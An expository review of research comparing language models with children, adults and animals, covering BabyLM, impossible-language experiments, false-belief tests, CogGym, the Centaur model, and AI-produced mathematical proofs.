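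The training is less childlike than the word limits suggest. The rules now allow a model to go through its text ten times, so it can process a billion words. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. In another study, GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to the kind of language it receives. However, both kinds of text may contain enough evidence for the ordinary constructions in BLiMP.

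*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a 2026 category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) reported a model for this category that beat their baseline by 11 points and ranked first when they submitted it. They used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The result is useful for engineering but is weak evidence about children, because the large language model was trained on far more language than any child hears.

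*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English BLiMP score in the standard 100-million-word category was 80.75% as of early May 2026. The official tests also include measures of human likeness, on which a model could do badly even if it does well on BLiMP. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes these measures, which check whether the words a model predicts poorly are the ones that slow human readers down, and whether it learns words in roughly the order children do.

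Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that universal grammar is necessary. A failure by GPT-2 might only reflect how GPT-2 learns. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe, for example, early networks trained to turn statements into questions, which learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025 another team used the same data with a more realistic training goal, and its models learned the right rule, based on sentence structure. So a learner can find the right rule without being born with it. But the data was not speech to children, so it is still unknown whether a child's input would be enough.

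### Impossible languages

In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is one that people could not acquire in the normal way, for example because its grammar depends on counting words. If a model learns such languages as easily as English, it lacks whatever bias shapes human languages, and its success with English reveals little about how children learn.

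*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the charge by rewriting the BabyLM text in several unnatural ways and training a separate GPT-2 on each version. The table applies some of these alterations to "She feeds the very small cat today". The programs used in the experiment rearranged pieces of words as well as whole words.

| Alteration | Result |
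|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | cat the today She very feeds small |
| One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | small She cat feeds today the very |
| A fixed order within each group of three | the She feeds cat very small today |
| Every other word first, then the rest | She the small today feeds very cat |
| Reversed after a randomly placed marker, R | She feeds R today cat small very the |
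| Verb ending, S, placed four words late | She feed the very small cat S today |

All of these changes except the random order can be reversed exactly, so in principle the altered text is as predictable as English. If a model predicts it less accurately, the reason is how the model learns.

Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. If it gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A language is easier to learn if perplexity on new sentences falls faster and further.

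Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random order was the hardest, followed by the fixed orders for whole sentences and then the shuffles within small groups. Reversed text was much closer to its control. The late verb endings made very little difference to overall perplexity, so the researchers looked at the verb endings alone. Models predicted them best when they came right after the verb, but also learned to expect them four words later.

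### Is the preference real?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the impossible languages hardest for GPT-2 to learn were hard for uninteresting reasons. They point out that a random order contains no word-order rule to learn, and that a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They say GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that this rules it out as a model of human learning.

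Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English, and that a model can be informative without sharing all human biases. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. But the participants were adults, and infants might not have learned it.

Studies of more languages disagree. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the same sentences translated into 12 languages. Each real language was easier for the model than its nine altered versions, except that Italian was about as easy with neighbouring words swapped. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled in groups of three, so perplexity could not separate real languages in general from impossible ones.

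*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real version was easier for GPT-2 to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance alone would give 27. It was no easier in seven of the nine languages when the researchers reversed whole sentences, and also in seven of the nine when they swapped the first and third words.

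Ziv and colleagues changed some training settings and split the text at spaces, while the earlier teams had split it into word pieces. They acknowledge that these choices could explain the difference but argue that a real preference should not be so fragile. Their count gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. Still, a bias this easy to lose seems too weak to explain why no human language works like the altered ones.

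A smaller study, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (February 2026), again found the opposite. GPT-2's prediction error was more than twice as high on reversed sentences as on natural ones. But each result came from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to chance.

### A preference for nearby clues

Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 prefers languages in which words close together help predict one another. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested this with artificial languages in which a symbol's nearest neighbors give no information about it. They interleaved two to nine separately generated streams of symbols, so that each symbol depended only on others further back. With two streams, "abc" and "xyz" would become "axbycz". In the comparison languages, the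 same streams followed one another.

GPT-2 ended up within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but it took longer to learn the interleaved ones, and longer still when there were more streams. A model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides showed no such delay. GPT-2's delay may therefore come from predicting text in one direction, which people also have to do when they listen. These languages had only six symbols, so the result may not carry over to real languages.

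This would explain much of the earlier pattern. Shuffling a sentence separates words that belong together, while reversing it keeps neighbours next to each other. GPT-2 does not learn all languages "with equal facility", so Chomsky and his coauthors were wrong about that. But it seems to favour any text in which nearby words provide useful clues, and the experiments provide little evidence that it strongly prefers the phrase structure Chomsky thinks is innate.

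*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a specially designed starting point for training increased GPT-style models' preference for natural text over impossible versions of it. Bowers and Mitchell point out that an earlier attempt to give networks humanlike biases did not make them learn from much less data. Learning from less data is the harder requirement, since universal grammar was meant to explain how quickly children learn language.

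In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using such experiments to find out which biases help a learner acquire human language. Futrell and Mahowald expect these biases to be soft preferences, some of them useful for much more than language. They think some could still be innate.

### Learning words from one child's recordings

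BabyLM models mostly learn from text alone, but children hear words while looking at things. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from a single child, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old, and transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at that moment. It had no built-in assumptions about word meanings. Some psychologists think children need such assumptions, for example that each thing has only one name.

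The researchers then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked quite different from the video, it was right only about 35% of the time.

The experiment shows that a general learning method can connect some common nouns with objects using part of one child's experience. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so real children have much more to learn from. But the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, which a baby has to do alone. Nouns for visible objects are also among the easiest words to learn this way, and the method would have more trouble with words like "because" or "think".

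### Combining known words in new ways

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They thought this ability required a system of symbols and rules, and that a network might learn one sentence without the other.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and a neural network on a small made-up language. In such a language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do it three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. Someone who then learns that "lug" means a blue circle should understand "lug fep" at once. People produced the right sequence a little over 80% of the time, and the network did about as well. It also made similar mistakes, partly because the researchers had included typical human errors in its training.

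The network had a standard design, but it was trained on a long series of small languages in which words kept changing their meanings, so it could not succeed by memorising them. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) notes that this exposed the network to many different grammars, which ordinary training on text does not do. The network learned to combine words systematically, which refutes the claim that a network needs built-in rules to do so. The result does not show that children learn this in the same way, and the network still did poorly on kinds of combination that were not in its training.

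### Analysing recursive sentences

Gašper Beguš and colleagues tested whether already trained language models could explicitly analyse recursion, which Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch had suggested might be the uniquely human part of language. They wrote 30 new sentences with phrases nested inside one another, such as "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology". Here "we revere" describes the ancients, and "the ancients we revere studied" describes the astronomy.

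OpenAI's o1 did much better than the other models. It identified the nested phrases, drew the sentence's structure as a tree, and added another layer of nesting. The test sentences were new, so o1 could not have copied the analyses from its training data. But that data probably included a great deal of linguistics, so the result is poor evidence about what a learner can work out from ordinary speech.

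Most native speakers could not draw such a tree either, although they use nested phrases every day. Similarly, Futrell and Mahowald say many people would also be confused by a test that defines "glart" and asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Analysing sentences in this way is a skill most speakers lack, so a model that fails at it may still have learned the grammar.

### Can language teach false beliefs?

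Children with stronger language skills tend to do better on false-belief tasks. One explanation is that people learn about minds partly from how others talk. If so, a model trained only on text should pick up some of the same sensitivity to what others believe. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in 41 models that anyone can download.

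In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In other versions, David is there when she moves it. The last sentence breaks off after "David thinks the wine is in the", or after a phrase about where he looks. The researchers compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. They used 192 versions of 12 stories and varied the order of the places, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the first or last one mentioned.

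Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Larger models generally did better, but none of seven additional models, most with about 70 billion parameters, exceeded 73.4%.

Trott and colleagues then asked whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. Knowing what David had seen still helped a great deal in predicting those answers, even when each model's probabilities were taken into account. The researchers conclude that language statistics explain some but not all of people's sensitivity to beliefs. They left out the strongest commercial models, so a better learner might extract more from the same kind of text.

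The statistics did account for a subtler effect. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original, often wrong, place when the sentence used "thinks" than when it described where David looked. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. We often say "he thinks" when we suspect someone is mistaken, so a reader could learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs from language alone.

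### Watching the ability develop

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same stories to Olmo2 and Pythia models at many points during training. The Pythia models had trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models. Neither model size nor the amount of training text was enough by itself. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, whatever their size, and so did the smallest Olmo2 model, despite its larger training set. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved, and they did so late in training.

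Even then, the larger models passed the false-belief stories only when the sentence contained "thinks". With "looks for", they did worse than chance before the developers' later rounds of training. Those rounds helped the largest model considerably, but it got worse at stories that used "thinks" when the character, David, had seen everything. Part of what it learned seems to be that "thinks" goes with the wrong place.

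The researchers checked this by asking about Marta, who moved the wine and so must know where it is. The largest model still tended to choose the garage after "Marta thinks". GPT-3.5 had made the same mistake in Ullman's story about Mark, who had moved the cat himself. The Olmo2 model was also more likely to get Marta's belief wrong when David's was false, as if it had mixed up the two characters.

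The model learned some skills in a sensible order. It could report where the wine was at the beginning and end of a story before it could handle false beliefs, and it could usually name the person who had moved the wine. But it could not reliably name the person who had first put the wine in the garage, even though it tracked that person's belief best. Someone who worked out that belief from what the person did and saw should also be able to name the person.

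Language can therefore teach a model something about beliefs, but these models learned it unreliably and needed orders of magnitude more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. Children learn to pass the standard task with far less language, but they also get constant practice dealing with other people.

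## Matched comparisons with adults, children and animals

A model and a person can get similar scores on a test and still make different mistakes. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a search game that psychologists designed to measure working memory. The player opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before, so a good player keeps track of where it has been. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so they mainly had trouble remembering. The models always had the record, yet GPT-5 scored only 0.63 when it saw the boxes as pictures. Its score rose to 0.99 when the researchers added text with no new information, which shows that it had trouble using what was in the picture.

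Counting right answers also doesn't work for questions that have none, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident. Some researchers therefore give people and models the same questions and compare their overall patterns of response. They check whether the models' answers are uncertain, varied or wrong on the same questions as people's.

### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared models with people on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, taken from 100 published papers. It tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover topics such as physical reasoning, causes, other minds, moral judgment and the meaning of indirect remarks. AI agents converted each experiment into a standard file, which researchers checked against the original. The same file produces both the web page people see and the prompt a model receives.

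Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers calculated R², the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's. If people's average ratings of three events were 10, 40 and 70, and a model's were 20, 80 and 50, the correlation would be 0.5 and R² would be 0.25. If the model's ratings were 40, 55 and 70, R² would be 1, because the model put the events in the same order and spaced them in the same proportions, even though two of its ratings were higher than people's. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's runs that did. They calculated R² for each experiment and averaged the results.

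To find out how high a score could reasonably be, the researchers randomly split the human participants into two halves and correlated the two halves' averages. Smaller groups give noisier averages, so they corrected each correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), which raises a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.95.

| Type of experiment | Best model, all experiments | Best model, experiments with enough data to measure human reliability | Human reliability | Random answers |
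|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Image | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in every case except the 0.60 on text, which came from xAI's Grok 4.3. For video, 0.23 is the fairer score to compare with people's 0.92, because both come from experiments with enough individual data. One of Gemini's two video scores may be wrong, because if it completed all 85 video experiments, it would have to fit the other 23 almost perfectly to average 0.43 overall.

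The human ceiling measures how well one group's average ratings match another's. A single person's ratings would usually match the group average less well, so a model that falls short of the ceiling may still be at least as typical as an individual person.

Models' answers also vary less than people's. When researchers asked the same question repeatedly, Gemini's answers varied 38% as much as answers from different people, and Claude Opus's varied 10% as much. A model can therefore match the average person's answers and still represent a group of people poorly.

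Among models that anyone can download, larger ones fitted people better. Once the researchers took size into account, newer models fitted people better only on video. Over the same two years, models' scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose much faster than their fit to people. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because computers can check answers in mathematics and code, which makes it easy to train models on those subjects.

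### Where models and people disagreed

Gemini's fit was lowest on physical reasoning, where it averaged 0.33 with images and 0.24 with video. In one experiment, people saw an object covered by a cloth and had to choose which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine of ten. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. It had treated the outline of the cloth as the outline of the object, whereas people can work out how a cloth would hang over a bicycle.

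Another experiment showed pirates walking straight to the place where they dug for treasure, passing close to a map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, giving this an average rating of 82 out of 100. Opus's average was 28 and GPT-5.2's was 36. GPT-5.2 wrote that the pirates had made a detour to get the map, so it had misread the picture before reasoning about what they knew. In some runs, Gemini described the scene correctly and gave ratings of 80 to 85.

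Some disagreements between the models and people were not mistakes. In a number game, an unknown program produced 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. All three models output "yes" every time, because all the numbers were odd, but only 2 of 11 people agreed. People seem to have also considered how close 41 was to the other numbers, which is a reasonable way to guess when many rules fit.

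The researchers picked these out as extreme cases, and fit varied greatly, even between experiments in the same paper. But Opus and Gemini tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, so the difficulty probably comes from something the models share.

### Are the models just better than people?

A model could also differ from people because it reasons better than they do. Wu and colleagues could check this directly only in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People got 79% right and Gemini 73%, which was not a significant difference. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers resembled theirs (a correlation of 0.72). If better reasoning made the models differ from people, we would expect the opposite. But 11 experiments are too few to settle the question, and most of the others ask for judgments that have no agreed right answer.

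To check whether poor data could explain the gap, the team also repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. The original results were therefore fairly reliable, and the conversion to a new format had not spoiled them.

To check for contamination, the researchers showed models the materials from 175 experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini named 29 titles correctly, and Opus named 5. Models did not match people significantly better on experiments whose titles they came closer to recalling. The check is crude, since a model could have learned from a paper without remembering its title. But contamination should make a model look more human, so it cannot explain the low scores.

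### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

The models in CogGym were mostly trained to be useful assistants, so a model trained to behave like a person might do better. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far. Many of the experiments involve choosing between gambles or learning which of several slot machines pays best.

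The researchers kept back 10% of the participants and measured the probability Centaur assigned to each choice these people made. They scored each choice as −ln(p), where p is that probability, and averaged the scores. The table converts these averages back to typical probabilities. For example, an average of 0.44 becomes e^(−0.44), or 64%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
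|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options where similar training tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions, a subject left out of the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), also reports that people took longer over choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty, and that Centaur's uncertainty predicted response times better than the other models' did.

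However, Centaur's advantage did not extend to CogGym's text experiments. Its fit there was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the standard assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. Training on millions of human choices about gambles and slot machines did not make Centaur especially good at predicting everyday judgments. The comparison does not cleanly test what the human data added, because Centaur started from a version of Llama without the assistant training.

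### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

Suppose someone playing two slot machines sticks with one for 50 turns, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to the other for the next 50. The rule "same as last time" predicts every choice after the first except the switch. But a player who followed that rule would never switch, and switching is the behaviour the experiment is designed to study.

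In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur for this weakness by letting it play alone, so that it saw only its own earlier choices. When the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama without the extra training adapted more like a human, although it was worse at predicting choices.

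Centaur also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. It kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do. Haznitrama and colleagues found that several recent language models reached the human range on the group's own version of the test, so this is not a general weakness of language models.

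Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In one slot-machine task, it earned and explored about as much as people overall. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the pattern the task was meant to reveal, which is that people explore more when they have more turns left.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. Centaur beat those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

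In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) told Centaur to always answer "J" instead of giving it the original instructions for four tasks. Centaur still predicted the real human choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions. I think this goes too far, because the text still showed earlier choices by a person who was not always answering "J", and Centaur was trained to predict that person's choices. The result shows that Centaur can often predict choices without the original instructions, but its predictions were significantly worse without them, so it was also using information about the task.

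Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics pointed out that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model without these faults might not explain anything, since a model can predict successfully without explaining. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought and could probably learn to predict any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced them. Guest and Martin made a similar point with their two clocks.

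Centaur can help people find a theory of the mind, though I agree that it is not one itself. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. A reasoning model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur's makers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In those cases, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations predicted the choices as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand.

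In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed 50 experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans. Testing with real people is essential because a theory built on simulated choices may describe Centaur's quirks rather than human behaviour.

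### Children as explorers

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which gives people access to what others have already worked out. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, one of the paper's authors, thinks it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a model is, as if it were a person. Children also imitate, but they discover new things by acting on the world and seeing what happens. In this view, comparing models with children can help show what a learner can get from other people's words and what it has to find out for itself.

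Yiu and colleagues tested this with problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is associated with coffee but does not help, while the pot looks nothing like a sleeve but can hold the cup. When asked which object went best with the sleeve, children aged three to seven chose the associated object 88% of the time and adults 85%. When asked to solve the problem, children chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were nearly as good as people at the associations but much worse at choosing the useful object.

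The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out how the machine behaved by trying different blocks. The researchers then described the children's experiments to language models and asked which blocks were blickets. The models struggled to work out the rule. Because the children had already chosen the experiments, the test measured how well the models drew conclusions from evidence, but didn't show whether they could choose good experiments themselves.

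In 2024 Yiu, Gopnik and others introduced KiVA, a set of visual analogies simple enough for children aged three to five. Solvers see an everyday object change, for example by rotating or doubling in number. Solvers then answer separately what kind of thing changed, how it changed, and what a new object would look like after the same change. The models tested could usually identify what had changed, such as colour or number, but they had more trouble identifying how it had changed and the most trouble applying the change to a new object. Children and adults did much better at all three steps. Even the best model, OpenAI's o1, did worse on rotation, reflection and number than on colour and size.

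All of these models are now old, and newer results fit the imitation view less well. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things out, and three leading models chose matching relations over familiar objects in the matching task described earlier. AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they could not have copied the proofs.

These results do not show that imitation alone is enough. Reasoning models also try different approaches during training and learn from the ones that earn a reward, which is closer to what Gopnik says children do than to reading a library. Her distinction between passing on knowledge and discovering it is still useful, but it no longer separates language models from children as neatly as it did in 2023.

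Gopnik still defends the broader view. In The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), she contrasts the legend of the golem, an artificial creature brought to life, with the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. Stone soup is an apt comparison for how models get most of their knowledge from people. CogGym also suggests that models still lack some of the physical understanding people normally get from handling things.

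### Methods from animal research

Researchers who study animals can't ask their subjects how they solve a problem, so they have become good at finding out in other ways. In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) propose using methods from animal research on language models. Their five principles overlap with Mitchell's, and some of their examples show how misleading a high score can be. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample with more than 90% accuracy. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose instead of learning to match.

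The number of pictures can also change how an animal solves the problem. Pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, but those trained with up to 768 learned the general rule. The same could happen with a model, so a test needs enough variety to make memorising impractical.

Rane and colleagues demonstrate their approach with transitive inference, which means working out how two things compare from how each compares with others. If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, A must be bigger than C. Researchers have found this ability in animals including monkeys, rats, fish and wasps. An early version of *Position* gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

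| What GPT-4o had to work from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven animals, ranked correctly by size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters, with a stated order | 92% |
| Seven animals, ranked in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Seven unrelated words, with an order it had to learn from feedback | 40% |

GPT-4o did worse when the stated order contradicted facts about real animals, so its answers did not depend on the logic alone. Like people, pigeons and monkeys, it made fewer errors when comparing items that were far apart in the order than items that were close together.

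The last row of the table comes from a task that researchers often use with animals:

1. The experimenter puts seven words in a hidden order, from A to G, and shows the model neighbouring pairs such as A and B, or B and C.
2. The model picks one word and learns whether it was right. The earlier word is always the right one. There are 60 of these training trials.
3. The model then has to choose between two words it has never seen together, such as B and F.

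The design prevents the new pairs from being solved by counting how often each item was right in training. A was always right and G always wrong, so a test with either of them would be too easy, but B and F had each been right in one pair and wrong in another. GPT-4o learned the training pairs within three to five attempts at each, but it scored 40% on the new pairs, which was no better than guessing.

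GPT-4o failed a task that wasps can pass, but poor logic may not be the reason. The feedback never showed that the words formed a ranking, so B could beat C and C could beat D without B beating D, as in rock-paper-scissors. Animals may pass because of how they learn. A learner could give each word a score, like a chess rating, and adjust it after each trial. A would end up with the highest score and G with the lowest, and the scores in between would tend to follow the same order. Even very simple neural networks can make transitive choices. GPT-4o could use a ranking when the prompt stated one, but it did not build one from separate pairs by itself.

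### The Animal-AI environment

Transitive inference can be tested with words, but many animal experiments involve moving around and finding food. Animal-AI is a simulated arena for experiments of this kind. The player, a person or a program, sees the arena from the inside and has to reach a piece of food, sometimes by going round a transparent wall or remembering food that has rolled out of sight. Programs competed on such tasks in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics without seeing the tests in advance.

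In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged six to ten. The children and the programs did about equally well at getting to the food. The children did much better on tasks that required taking a detour, working out by elimination where the food must be, or remembering a hidden object. Both groups did poorly on tasks that required using a tool, so the programs' failures on those tasks do not point to a difference from children.

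Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models in the same arena in 2024. The models had no special training for it, but they could describe what they saw and issue commands to move. They completed some of the tasks, but children did better. Because children and models use the same arena, researchers can rerun these tests with newer models to see whether the gap has closed.

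## Original discovery in mathematics and research

In nearly all the tests described so far, the experimenter already knew either the right answer or how people respond. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so a machine that solves one cannot have memorised the solution. Such problems therefore test the old claim that machines can't produce anything original.

Ada Lovelace made an early version of this claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered two readings of her objection in his 1950 paper. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied that nobody can be certain their own work is new, since it may have grown from what they were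 taught. To the claim that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. In mathematics, for example, every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, but finding the proof can take centuries.

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could now help with proving a certain kind of theorem about quantum computers, which he called the most "quintessentially human" intellectual activity. Willison (2025) quotes him as adding that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper. Fourteen months later, an AI system proved a conjecture named after Aaronson.

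### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Most of the dramatic speedups known for quantum computers depend on a rare pattern in the input, such as a sequence that repeats. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could also answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer readings of the string than an ordinary computer needs. In the late 2000s they showed that it could not, provided that a certain conjecture about polynomials was true. An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum one as follows:

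1. If the quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, in which no term multiplies more than 2T bits together.
2. The ordinary computer finds the bit with the most influence on this probability and reads it.
3. It puts the value of that bit into the polynomial and goes back to step 2.
4. When no remaining bit has much influence, the conjecture implies that the probability hardly varies, so the computer can estimate it without reading any more.

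PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is a bit. A bit's influence is the squared change in the total when that bit is flipped, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes the total by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the total by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. A computer should therefore read x₄ first. The conjecture rules out the possibility that, with millions of bits, the variation is spread so thinly that no single bit is worth reading.

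The research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice.

People built the system and checked the result. David Turturean led the work, Jim Halverson checked the proof, and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). The proof also builds on published ideas, including work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way".

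In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he does not know how much PSI's system contributed and how much Anthropic's model did. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. But PSI's staff got the machine to do something they did not know how to do themselves, which Lovelace's description rules out.

### Spanning trees and matrix multiplication

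People contributed even less to a result about minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to connect many towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the cost of every possible link. A simple method is to add links one at a time, cheapest first, skipping any that would complete a loop. But this requires sorting the links, which takes about 20 comparisons per link for a million links, and more for a longer list. A 1995 method avoids this by making random choices, and its average running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. For decades nobody knew how to guarantee such a running time without randomness.

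In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that does so. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson reported in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the model's output.

The next day OpenAI released a proof about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. With the schoolbook method, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8. Researchers had gradually found faster methods, and many expected the best possible one to bring the factor down to about 4. OpenAI's model proved that the limit is 2 to the power 9/4, or about 4.76, so it could not have got the answer by repeating what experts believed. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026)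 says he had never expected proving that 4 was out of reach to be much easier than solving P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field.

### Old ideas in new places

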